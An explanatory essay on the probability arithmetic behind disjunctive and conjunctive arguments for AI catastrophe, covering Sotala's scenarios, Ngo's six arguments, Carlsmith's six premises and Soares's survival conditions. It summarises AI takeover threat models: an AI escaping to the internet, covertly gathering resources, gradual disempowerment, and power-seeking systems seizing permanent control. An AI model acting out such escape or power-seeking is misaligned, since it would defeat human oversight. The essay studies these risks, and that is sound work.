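# Long lists of arguments for AI catastrophe or AI optimism: independent support or a search for reasons?

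## What does it mean to say that the case for AI catastrophe is disjunctive?

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Many of them describe their case as *disjunctive*. In logic, a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B or C", which is true if at least one of its parts is true. These researchers claim that a catastrophe could happen in several ways, each sufficient on its own, so a critic who refutes one has not refuted the others. Other people are suspicious of such lists. They say that someone who adds a new item whenever an old one is refuted probably started with the conclusion and looked for reasons afterward.

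Kaj Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019; Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024) opens with people who reject one key premise of the case for AI catastrophe and then discard the whole analysis. Most discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person) had followed a single story: a research group builds an AGI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala grants that critics are right to find "lots of burdensome details" in such stories. Every added detail is one more thing that has to be true, so a story can become less probable even as it becomes more vivid. The chapter therefore collects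 the different ways in which things could go wrong, to see whether the case really depends on premises that are so easy to reject.

He builds his scenarios by combining answers to five questions: how large an advantage the AI gains, how capable it has to be before it stops cooperating, where its capability comes from, how it comes to act on its own, and how many such AIs there are. In the "classic takeover", an AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, rapidly improves itself, escapes to the internet and secretly gathers resources before it strikes. In the "gradual takeover", companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems because each handover benefits them. There is no single moment when people lose control, but eventually the systems make all the decisions and too much depends on them for anyone to change course. In "the wars of the desperate AIs",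 many half-capable systems each decide to act despite a poor chance of success, because a stronger rival may soon appear and make their chances even worse. Several of them do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. Running the AI on an escape-proof computer would prevent the classic takeover but not the gradual one.

Part of this variety comes from a wider definition of disaster. Earlier writers had asked whether an AI could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world completely. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", enough to put society at risk of a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. More routes meet this lower threshold, but they don't all lead to the same outcome, so a reader asking about human extinction cannot simply add them up. Sotala does argue that a lesser catastrophe could weaken institutions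 and so make a later, worse failure more likely. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also chose several pathways over one detailed story, but they distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and point out that evidence of severe disruption falls well short of evidence for any of those.

A commenter asked Sotala whether he meant the scenarios to persuade people troubled by burdensome details or to guide the choice of safeguards, and he answered "Both." The two purposes call for different lists. Someone planning safeguards wants unlikely routes included, since each may need its own defence, but those routes should affect how worried a person is only in proportion to their probability.

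### Three structures under one name

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the standard definitions. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions would cause the disaster, so the disaster is at least as probable as each condition. A conjunctive model requires all the conditions to hold, which makes the disaster at most as probable as each of them. People use "disjunctive" loosely for three different structures, and refuting one item has a different effect in each.

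The differences are easiest to see with credences, the probabilities that a person assigns to claims. For example, someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*).

A cellar might flood this winter because a pipe bursts, with probability 0.1, or because the river rises, with probability 0.2. If the two are independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other, the cellar stays dry with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and floods with probability 0.28. If a plumber then shows that the pipe is sound, the probability of a flood drops to 0.2, the probability that the river rises. Sotala's scenarios have the same structure, *several routes to one event*. Refuting a route removes whatever probability that route added. Refuting every route on a complete list would bring the probability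 to zero.

*Several arguments for one claim* can look like a disjunctive case on the page. Suppose the owner of a house is away and wonders whether her cellar is flooded now. Her credence is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a moisture sensor sends an alert, which it does with probability 0.6 if the cellar is flooded and 0.1 if it is dry. The alert's likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and multiplying the odds by it gives 6 to 4. A neighbour then mentions a damp smell, with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds to 12 to 4, a credence of 0.75. (The second multiplication assumes that the neighbour did not know about the alert. Someone who had heard of it might start to smell damp, and the owner would be counting one clue twice.) If she now learns that the sensor has a dying battery and sends alerts at random, her credence falls to one third. If the smell is discredited too, her credence returns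 to 0.2 rather than falling to zero, because the alert and the smell were evidence of a flood, not ways for water to get in.

The research group AI Impacts published a list of this kind in 2024, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One item, "catastrophic tools", describes a route to catastrophe in which AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands. Another item is expert opinion, because the median members of several expert groups frequently put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at something like 0.4% to 5%. That may be a reason to believe in the danger, but it doesn't describe a way the catastrophe could happen. A footnote to the list warns that the arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some describe the same causal path using different concepts. When the list was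 discussed on the forum LessWrong, one reader advised against asking people for a likelihood ratio for each argument, because the ratios are not independent and so can't simply be multiplied.

People also call a case disjunctive when they are counting *hurdles that humanity must clear to survive*. Suppose three storms are coming, and the cellar has a 0.9 probability of staying dry in each, given that it stayed dry in the ones before. The probability that it stays dry all winter is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If a forecaster shows that one storm will miss the town, the probability rises only to 0.81, because two storms are still coming. Counting hurdles is logically equivalent to counting routes, because "dry in every storm" is the denial of "flooded in the first or the second or the third". But the burden of proof seems to change, since someone who predicts a dry cellar needs a good answer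 for every storm, while someone who predicts a flood has to be right about only one. And if humanity has no hope of clearing one hurdle, it won't survive, however easy the others are.

Sotala moves between routes and hurdles without saying so. An earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, presents the risk as several pathways, each enough to cause catastrophe by itself, and concludes that people would have to deal with all of them. The chapter adds that in a world with many AIs, the defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Nate Soares, who also calls the case disjunctive, starts from the hurdles, listing things that must go right.

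*AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that any one of many AGI projects could bring about doom, but only if four conditions all hold for that project. The system must pursue goals in a way that gives it reason to take over (0.35), its developers must fail to align it, that is, to give it goals compatible with theirs (0.25), it must get access to real-world resources (0.75), and it must be powerful enough to succeed (0.8). Each probability is conditional on the ones before, and the product is 5.25%. The essay estimates the risk from all projects together at about 25%. If the projects were independent and equally risky, five or six would be enough to reach that total. The essay allows for a very large number of projects, but the total stays near 25% because it expects the risk per project to fall and the outcomes to be highly correlated. The estimate therefore depends more on those two expectations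 than on the argument being disjunctive.

### What the items share

A shared premise is an assumption that several items on a list depend on, so if it is false, they all fail. Suppose the cellar has a pump that fails with probability 0.1, and water does damage only when the pump has failed. The probability of damage then cannot exceed 0.1, however many ways the owner lists for water to get in.

Engineers draw this kind of dependence as a fault tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the method, which the nuclear industry uses to trace the causes of system failures. The accident sits at the top, and gates marked AND and OR connect it to possible causes below. An AND gate needs all of its inputs and an OR gate needs only one. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied fault trees to AI. The top of their tree requires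 both that an AI becomes superintelligent and gains a decisive advantage, and that its actions are unsafe. Each of these requires three further conditions to hold. The upper layers of the model are therefore conjunctive, although Sotala's chapter, the best-known disjunctive one, builds on it.

Sotala writes that most arguments for AI risk combine a capability claim, that an AI could become able to do serious harm, with a value claim, that it could act on values that conflict with humanity's. His chapter explores many ways the capability claim could come true and leaves a full treatment of the value claim to others. Nearly all of its alternatives therefore support only one of two claims that must both be true. A reader whose credence in the value claim is 0.2 should not go above 0.2 for all the chapter's routes taken together, no matter how many ways of gaining power it describes. This doesn't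 refute Sotala, since the value claim may be highly probable. But a critic would achieve more with a good objection to the value claim, which would undermine almost the whole chapter, than with an objection to the escape over the internet, which would remove only one route. For defenders, Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that blocking an essential step lowers the risk of its own pathway, but that a claim about the overall risk must also consider the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share.

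The number of items on a list means less than it seems to, because somebody has to decide where one item stops and the next begins. As *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out, any event can be written as an arbitrary number of "and"s or "or"s. Ten necessary conditions with a probability of 0.99 each, if independent, still leave the outcome at about 0.90. Ten routes with a probability of 0.01 each cannot bring it above 0.10. Counts also vary across published overviews of AI risk, and a higher count doesn't mean proportionally more danger. Among the overviews surveyed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), one has three pathways (misalignment, a single point of failure and overreliance), another has four categories (malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs), and a third has two types (decisive and accumulative).

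### Six arguments and two readings

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, came back from a conference on beneficial AGI in 2019 struck by how varied the participants' reasons for worrying were. He had taken the lines of thought he knew for facets of one idea. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) sorts them into six:

1. Maximisers are dangerous. A superintelligent AI will act as if it were maximising some numerical score, nobody can write down a score that captures human values, and an AI that pushes hard for anything else will seize control before people can correct it. Ngo names this as the main thesis of the field's founders.
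2. The target loading problem. Even someone who knew exactly what to ask for would not know how to build an agent that tries to do it. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, and humans ended up wanting other things.
3. The prosaic alignment problem. AIs built without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence become the dominant economic actors, competition punishes developers who slow down to be careful, and human values gradually lose their hold on the future.
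4. The human safety problem. No person is safe with absolute power over very long periods, so even an AI that faithfully carries out an altruist's values may lead somewhere terrible.
5. Misuse and vulnerabilities. An AI that does what people intend could still give them new weapons, support a stable dictatorship or let a software bug loose on a planetary project.
6. Large impacts. AGI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In a stronger version, it will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet.

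Ngo calls these arguments "distinct" in the sense that a person can believe any one of them without believing any of the others, although he admits they overlap a good deal. This is weaker than independence, because logically separable arguments can still tend to be right or wrong together. Ngo later came to see the first three, along with the strong version of the sixth, as facets of one core argument about humans becoming the second species, which shortened his list without a critic refuting anything on it.

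Ngo offers two ways to read a list of six arguments for the same conclusion. As a general rule, he writes, the more arguments support a statement, the more likely it is to be true. On this reading, a long list makes the conclusion robust because the arguments have different weak points, so no single mistake can defeat them all. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) appeals to the same idea when he compares his own work on AI catastrophe with a related paper by Kasirzadeh. The two use different framings and evidence, which he thinks strengthens the case for taking a whole family of threats seriously.

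Ngo then leans the other way. He says that weak arguments are easy to make up and that one strong argument can outweigh all of them, so the proliferation is weak evidence against the arguments' quality. If a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition", which is thinking that starts from the answer somebody wants. On this reading, the list comes from motivated accumulation, in which people gather arguments for a conclusion they already hold and replace the ones that critics rebut. Ngo thinks the worry is greater when a community treats the belief as socially important and when nobody has made clear which assumptions the arguments share. Wei Dai, who had taken part in the field's early discussions, objected that many of the six arguments had been there from the start.

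The readings are compatible, because one concerns the content of the arguments and the other how they came to be listed. Ngo does not choose between them outright. Crediting Beth Barnes with the idea, he compares the AI arguments to worries people might have had about nuclear weapons before any existed, such as that the weapons might be used deliberately, go off by accident, start a much larger chain reaction than anticipated, or destabilise politics. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s could have had motives as mixed as those of AI safety advocates, and its overall concern would still have been valid. The comparison shows that a real and complicated danger can give rise to a long list. But the nuclear worries are mostly routes to catastrophe, whereas Ngo's six arguments are a mixture. Misuse covers several routes, the weak version of large impacts specifies none, and the first three items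 describe overlapping ways for an AI to end up with the wrong goals. The comparison is much less reassuring about a list whose items turn out to be one argument in several wordings.

Optimists write lists too, and the same question applies to them. A list of ways in which humanity could survive the development of powerful AI is as disjunctive as Sotala's chapter, since any one of them would be enough, but the items on it can also share premises. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* appeared soon after AI Impacts' ten arguments, as a reply by an AI researcher who professes to be mildly worried. Because the number matches, readers may suspect that the researcher went looking for ten arguments rather than starting with ten separate reasons for reassurance. The researcher does not deny that a sufficiently powerful AI could threaten humanity, and argues only that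 the danger is still far off. If most of the ten arguments depend on that judgement about timing, an error in it would undermine all of those at once.

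## How much does each added route raise the probability of catastrophe?

Suppose someone lists ten routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe this century and gives each a probability of 5%. The probability that at least one of them leads to a catastrophe can then lie anywhere between 5% and 50%, depending on how the routes are related. (The figures in this example are illustrations that keep the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates of the danger from AI.)

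If the routes are independent, it is easiest to start from survival. The chance of escaping one route is 0.95. The chance of escaping all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, which is 0.599, so the probability of catastrophe is 40.1%. For n independent routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

or, in shorter notation, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

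When the routes are not independent, this formula can be wrong in either direction, but two limits always hold. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) explain them in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, for engineers who combine the probabilities of different failures. The total probability of catastrophe is at least the largest single probability, because it includes every catastrophe by the most likely route. It is at most the sum of the probabilities, or 100% if the sum is higher, because the sum counts a future twice if two routes lead to catastrophe in it. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter limits are possible without knowing something about how the events depend on one another.

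If ten routes to catastrophe each succeed in 50 of 1,000 possible futures, there are 500 successes in all, however the routes are related. The more these successes overlap, the fewer futures end in catastrophe. The total is 500 futures if no two successes fall in the same one, about 401 if the routes are independent, since some futures then contain two or three successes, and only 50 if all ten routes succeed in exactly the same futures.

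Even when routes are independent, each one adds less to the total probability than the one before. If each has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, the first adds 5 percentage points, but the tenth adds only 3.2, because it matters only in the 63% of cases where none of the other nine causes catastrophe. A twentieth would add 1.9. Refuting one of the ten lowers the total from 40.1% to 37.0%, so in this example the defender of a disjunctive argument is right that the conclusion survives losing one item.

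Nearly all of the probability in a long list may also come from one entry. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* gives its own estimate of 5.25% for the first AGI project, along with a more pessimistic set of figures for that project that multiply to about 45%. If someone accepted the pessimistic figures and added nine other routes at 1% each, the total would rise by at most nine percentage points, and by about five if all the routes were independent.

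### Which way does dependence push the total?

Ferson and colleagues also give bounds for when an analyst knows only the direction of the dependence. If one event makes the others more likely, or at least no less likely, the probability that at least one occurs lies between the largest single probability and the figure for independence. If one event makes the others less likely, it lies between the figure for independence and the sum of the probabilities. So for ten positively related routes, the total probability is at most 40.1%.

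Routes to an AI catastrophe are probably positively related, since an AI capable of succeeding by one route is likely to be capable of others. The workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes a similar point about the steps within a single scenario, where a model that is useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for evading detection. The paper says that most current risk models nevertheless assume independence and that the assumption is "rarely justified". Modellers assume independence partly because the alternative takes more work. They would have to specify how each pair of quantities is related, and five quantities form ten pairs while ten form forty-five.

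When any one of several events is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is lower if the events tend to occur together than if they are independent, provided their individual probabilities stay the same. Suppose two events have probabilities of 29% and 22%. If they are independent, the chance of both is 6.4% and the chance of at least one is 44.6%. If the rarer event occurs only when the more common one does, the chance of both rises to 22%, but the chance of at least one falls to 29%. The same kind of dependence raises the risk when an accident requires several failures together. In engineering, for example, a fire or a flood can disable a safety system and its backup at once, and Ferson and colleagues note that such shared causes often matter more than random hardware faults.

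If twenty AGI projects each carried the 5.25% risk of catastrophe given in *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, and their outcomes were independent, the total risk would be 66%. The essay's total is only about 25% because it assumes that outcomes are correlated and that the risk per project falls.

### A shared premise puts a ceiling on the list

Now let all ten routes need the same premise, for instance that advanced AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Give the premise a probability of 20%. If it holds, each route has a 25% chance of leading to catastrophe, independently of the others. If it fails, none of them can. Each route still has a probability of 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, so a person who considered the routes one at a time would write down the same ten numbers as before. The total, however, is

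0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) = 18.9%.

All 500 successes now fall within the 200 futures in which the premise is true. Routes that depend on the premise can't lead to catastrophe in the other 800, so no list of such routes can raise the total probability above 20%.

| Number of routes at 5% each | Total if independent | Total if all need the shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.3% |
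| 10 | 40.1% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 19.9% |
| 50 | 92.3% | just under 20% |

Adding the tenth route raises the total by only 0.4 points here, and refuting any one of the ten lowers it by the same amount, from 18.9% to 18.5%. This is because in more than nine out of ten of the futures where that route would have led to catastrophe, another would have too. Halving the chance of every route, given the premise, lowers the total to 14.7%, whereas halving the probability of the premise lowers it to 9.4%.

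A defender gains most by adding a route that doesn't need the premise. Suppose nine routes share the premise and a tenth, which might be misuse of an obedient AI, is independent of the premise and of the other routes. The total probability is then 22.6%. The tenth route adds 4.1 points, about eleven times as much as it would have added if it had shared the premise, although its own probability is the same 5%. Real cases can easily have this mixed form. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone.

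Barrett and Baum's model includes several routes that depend on a shared premise. It concerns a "seed AI", an AI that can start a process of repeated self-improvement. They list several ways people might build one: an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, a narrower system that is especially good at AI research, a design based partly on the brain, or a complete digital emulation of a brain. Each added way makes it more likely that somebody builds a seed AI. But the model also requires, among other conditions, that self-improvement can lead to superintelligence, and adding more ways to build a seed AI does not make that more likely.

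Even experts sometimes can't tell whether conditions are alternatives or joint requirements. When Barrett and Baum model the safety measures that developers might build into an AI, they mark two of the gates "AND/OR?" because they don't know whether one failed measure would be enough for the AI's goals to turn out unsafe or whether several would have to fail. If two independent failures each have a 30% probability, the probability of unsafe goals is 51% if either is enough and 9% if both are necessary, a larger difference than most additions to a list could make.

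### One route under several names

The formula also assumes that the entries are different routes. If the ten names on the list stand for only four distinct routes at 5% each, the total under independence is 18.5%. Splitting a route is harmless if its probability is split too. Someone who divides "an AI escapes from its developers" into escape through the internet and escape by persuading an employee has to keep their combined probability at 5%, rather than assign 5% to each.

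Categories of risk often overlap, which makes it easy to count the same danger more than once. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, contains many overlapping entries. A person who assigned a probability to each entry and then combined them would count some dangers several times. The overlap isn't a problem for the catalogue itself, because its users mainly want it to be complete.

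Dividing risks into finer categories can also lengthen a list. One part of Barrett and Baum's tree model has thirty bottom-level entries for ways that human attempts to make an AI's goals safe can fail. These come from combining three kinds of attempt, five kinds of failure and two periods, before and during the AI's rapid improvement, rather than from thirty separate discoveries about what could go wrong. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities to these entries. If a reader treated them as independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% probability each, the combined probability would be 78.5%. Distinguishing two kinds of developer would then double the number of entries without changing the actual risk.

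Published estimates leave room for the same error. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10. An existential catastrophe, as Ord defines it, destroys humanity's long-term potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* asks what the figure covers and distinguishes five possibilities:

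- an AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want;
- an AI that is trying but makes a catastrophic mistake;
- an AI that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- an AI that serves what humanity believes it values instead of what it truly values;
- a system with no goals of its own that destabilises something else, such as nuclear strategy.

Ord mainly discusses an AI that seizes control, but also mentions misuse and a slow drift of power to AI systems as "other threats". It is unclear whether Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 includes them. Suppose a reader assumes that it covers only an AI seizing control and adds the other four routes at 3% each. If all five are independent, the total is about 20%. If Ord's estimate already included all five, the reader has doubled it by misunderstanding what it covers.

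### Routes that compete

An extinction in 2040 rules out an extinction in 2060. Medical statisticians call events that exclude one another competing risks. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives the example of a patient who dies of cancer and so can no longer have the heart attack or other cardiovascular event that a trial is counting. The usual way of estimating such risks, the Kaplan–Meier method, gives the risk of an event as if nothing else could happen first. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* cites several works for the claim that this overestimates how often the event will occur. The Aalen–Johansen method instead estimates the share of patients who will experience the event, given that something else may happen to them first.

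A probability of 5% for a route to extinction has the same ambiguity. It may mean the chance that the route would cause extinction if no other route had done so first. If the ten routes come one after another, the first causes extinction with probability 5%, the second with probability 4.75%, and the tenth with probability 3.2%. The ten probabilities add up to 40.1%, the same result as for independent routes. Adding 5% ten times instead gives 50%, which is too high.

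But the 5% may also be the chance that this route is the one that actually causes the extinction. Only one route can be the actual cause, so the chances don't overlap, and the correct total is 50%. Chances of this kind can't add up to more than 100%, so a list of twenty-five routes at 5% each is incoherent.

Competition among routes also reduces how much a safeguard lowers the total risk. In the sequence just described, a measure that completely blocks the first route removes a 5% risk but lowers the total by only 3.2 percentage points, because another route sometimes causes the catastrophe later. This applies strictly only to outcomes that can happen just once, whereas a catastrophe that kills ten million people could be followed by another.

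### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

The discussion so far has taken the 5% as given. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has described how small errors in such figures can make an improbable event look probable. Someone lists many mutually exclusive ways the event could happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and adds the probabilities up. With enough items, the total becomes very large. The argument looks convincing because people tend to find moderate probabilities reasonable, so no single figure stands out as a mistake. The contributor proposes calling this a kind of "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", after the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability.

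Suppose the true probability of each route in the running example is 2% rather than 5%. Ten independent routes then give a total of 18.3% instead of 40.1%, and ten mutually exclusive routes, as in the contributor's version, give 20% instead of 50%. Most people could not tell by intuition whether an unprecedented event has a probability of 2% or 5%, and both sound like modest guesses. Ord warns that each estimate in *The Precipice* could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even that range surprisingly narrow for the subject. If all ten 5% estimates in the example were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the total for independent routes could be as low as 15% or as high as 80%.

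The direction of the individual errors matters more than their size. When some guesses are too high and others too low, much of the error cancels out over a long list, but a habit of rounding up inflates the total with every entry. Suppose someone feels that any route that isn't absurd deserves at least 1%, and lists a hundred of them. If the routes are independent, their combined probability is at least 63%. If the average route really has a probability of one in two thousand, the total should be about 5%. Very long lists are especially prone to this error because most of their entries have to be improbable, and people have little feeling for the difference between one in a hundred and one in two thousand.

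If a person overestimates every independent route by a factor of 2.5, however, the total is too high by a factor of at most 2.5, whereas errors in a chain of necessary stages multiply. The error in percentage points grows as the list gets longer, but the ratio stays within that limit. So a critic who thinks a total is ten times too high has to believe that some items are at least ten times too high, unless the problem is overlap or a shared premise.

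The contributor's main restriction is that a disjunctive argument commits this fallacy only if it overestimates the probabilities of its components, explicitly or implicitly. A long list doesn't prove that it does. If ten independent routes each have a 5% probability, the probability that at least one occurs is 40.1%, and a critic who calls the list a fallacy without disputing any of the figures has not found a fault in it.

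The contributor rarely sees anyone add up the probabilities of many routes. More often, in the contributor's experience, people just say that the case for something is disjunctive, which leaves no figures to dispute. That description fits ten routes at 5% each as well as ten at 0.1% each, although the second list totals at most 1%. It also leaves out whether the routes overlap or depend on a shared premise. Listeners may still assume that the total is high, and without figures neither they nor a critic can check that possible overestimate against evidence. Writing "5%" next to a route may be little more than a guess, but it lets someone else suggest 2% instead and work out the difference.

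Lists can also understate the risk by leaving routes out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that when the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of what could happen, the result may be only a lower bound on the risk. Even that holds only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high. Barrett and Baum try to allow for omissions with branches marked "other". Ord estimates about a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen risks of human origin will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, some thirty times his figure for nuclear war. Such an entry can correct a list that is too short, but it is harder to check than any other because it describes no mechanism for a critic to examine.

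## Is it catastrophe or survival that needs many things to go right?

Listing many ways catastrophe could happen raises an estimate of its probability, while listing many steps it requires lowers the estimate. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed six things that must all happen before AI systems permanently take power from humanity, and put the chance of all six by 2070 at about 5%. Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, listed things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and put the chance of ruin "in our lifetimes" above 90%. Carlsmith was working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. Both estimates cover the risk from AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests and exclude deliberate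 misuse.

### Six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand how gaining power would help them carry out those plans. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
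2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage between them (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
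6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40%, partly because developers may find it fairly easy to train away most tendencies to seek power. He gives the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of all human control. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises, for example if somebody builds such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

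He also warns that the figures are unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. A small increase in each premise's probability is enough to double the total. Six premises at 61% each give about 5%, his original estimate, and six at 68% give about 10%. A reader who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures gets 9.9%.

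### The hurdles to survival

Soares wrote his post because people kept asking how he could be so sure that humanity would hit the narrow target of catastrophe. He thinks survival is the narrow target, and he sorts the conditions for survival into three groups.

One group of conditions concerns the state of the world. There must be a way to use an early AGI to stop anyone else's from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know about it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to build and align its system, so either it must be years ahead of its rivals or they must be very cautious. Governments must not get in the way. Another group concerns the technical work. Alignment researchers must be central to the system's development, foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of this before there is an AGI to study. The remaining conditions apply inside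 the organisation. Its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, its staff must notice warning signs, and nobody may leak the technology or leave to build a rival system.

Soares lists about fifteen sub-conditions, attaches no probabilities to them, and calls the whole thing a toy model. When he calls ruin disjunctive, he is counting the conditions for avoiding it, as in the example of the cellar and the three storms.

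### Silver's six stages

The main objection to reasoning of this kind comes from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As Morris (2016) recalls, Silver and his team at FiveThirtyEight compared Trump to earlier flimsy candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through, from the early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to a 1.6% chance overall.

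By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called Silver's estimate an example of the *multiple-stage fallacy* and described three errors that usually produce it.

The most important mistake is to multiply the wrong probabilities. The figure for a later stage should be the chance that Trump passes it given that he has passed all the earlier ones. Suppose that in 2015 Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance of passing any single stage, considered alone, would be 50%. But his chance of passing all six would be about 27%, because a strong candidate passes them all more than half the time. After four successes, he would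 almost certainly be a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two would be 81%. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes a person's mind less than living through it.

Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when it can be skipped. Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's last stage never happened, although Yudkowsky doesn't think this error mattered much to the forecast. Finally, people prefer middling probabilities. Few forecasters in 2015 would have dared to give any of Trump's stages 90%, and a person who never goes above 80% can make any event look improbable by adding stages, which a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do.

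One nomination can't prove that 2% was wrong, since events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen. The 25% for the last two stages is easier to fault. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver concluded that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". The six stages would have had to average about 70% to reach that range. So an error of about twenty percentage points per stage, which is easy to miss in any one estimate, made the total five to ten times too low.

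### In defence of multiplying

The word "fallacy" suggests that nobody should multiply stages at all. But the rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

is a theorem, and it holds for every set of events. In the example of the strong or weak candidate, the correct conditional figures are 50%, 82%, 89% and then 90% three times, and their product is the correct 27%. An estimate by stages can go wrong only if some of the figures are wrong or some of the stages aren't really necessary.

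Jeff Kaufman made this defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had used one of his posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. He replied that all his probabilities had been conditional from the start. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running a revived mind on a computer would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that stage would have very cheap computers. He had left out alternative routes because he thought them far less likely than the main one. He denied that his scepticism was motivated, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

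He did concede that it is hard to condition fully on a surprise. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why this matters for cryonics. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a body would be frozen well and stay frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, and most of the later obstacles would then look smaller too.

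Kaufman's best evidence that the method works comes from business. Companies routinely estimate what share of the people who see an advertisement will visit a website, then sign up, then buy, and multiplying these rates works much better than guessing the result directly. But companies can measure each rate by counting thousands of customers, while nobody has a rate for how often a trillion dollars of damage by AI leads to the loss of all human control.

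### Did the method produce Carlsmith's 5%?

Soares thinks it largely did. His review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, points out that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.5% and three steps give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

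Carlsmith anticipated this worry in an appendix to his report, which shortens the argument to three premises and also restates it in positive form, as the probability that each condition for catastrophe fails. Both versions give about the same answer, 5% for catastrophe and 95% for its absence. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent across the versions and was already used to thinking in six steps. Soares objects to the positive version in particular, because in it humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of the premises is false, so the same habit of choosing middling figures pushes the probability of survival up to 63 in 64. Carlsmith answers that he meant this version to correct for a different bias, the feeling that it is more virtuous to give a low probability to whatever claim is stated.

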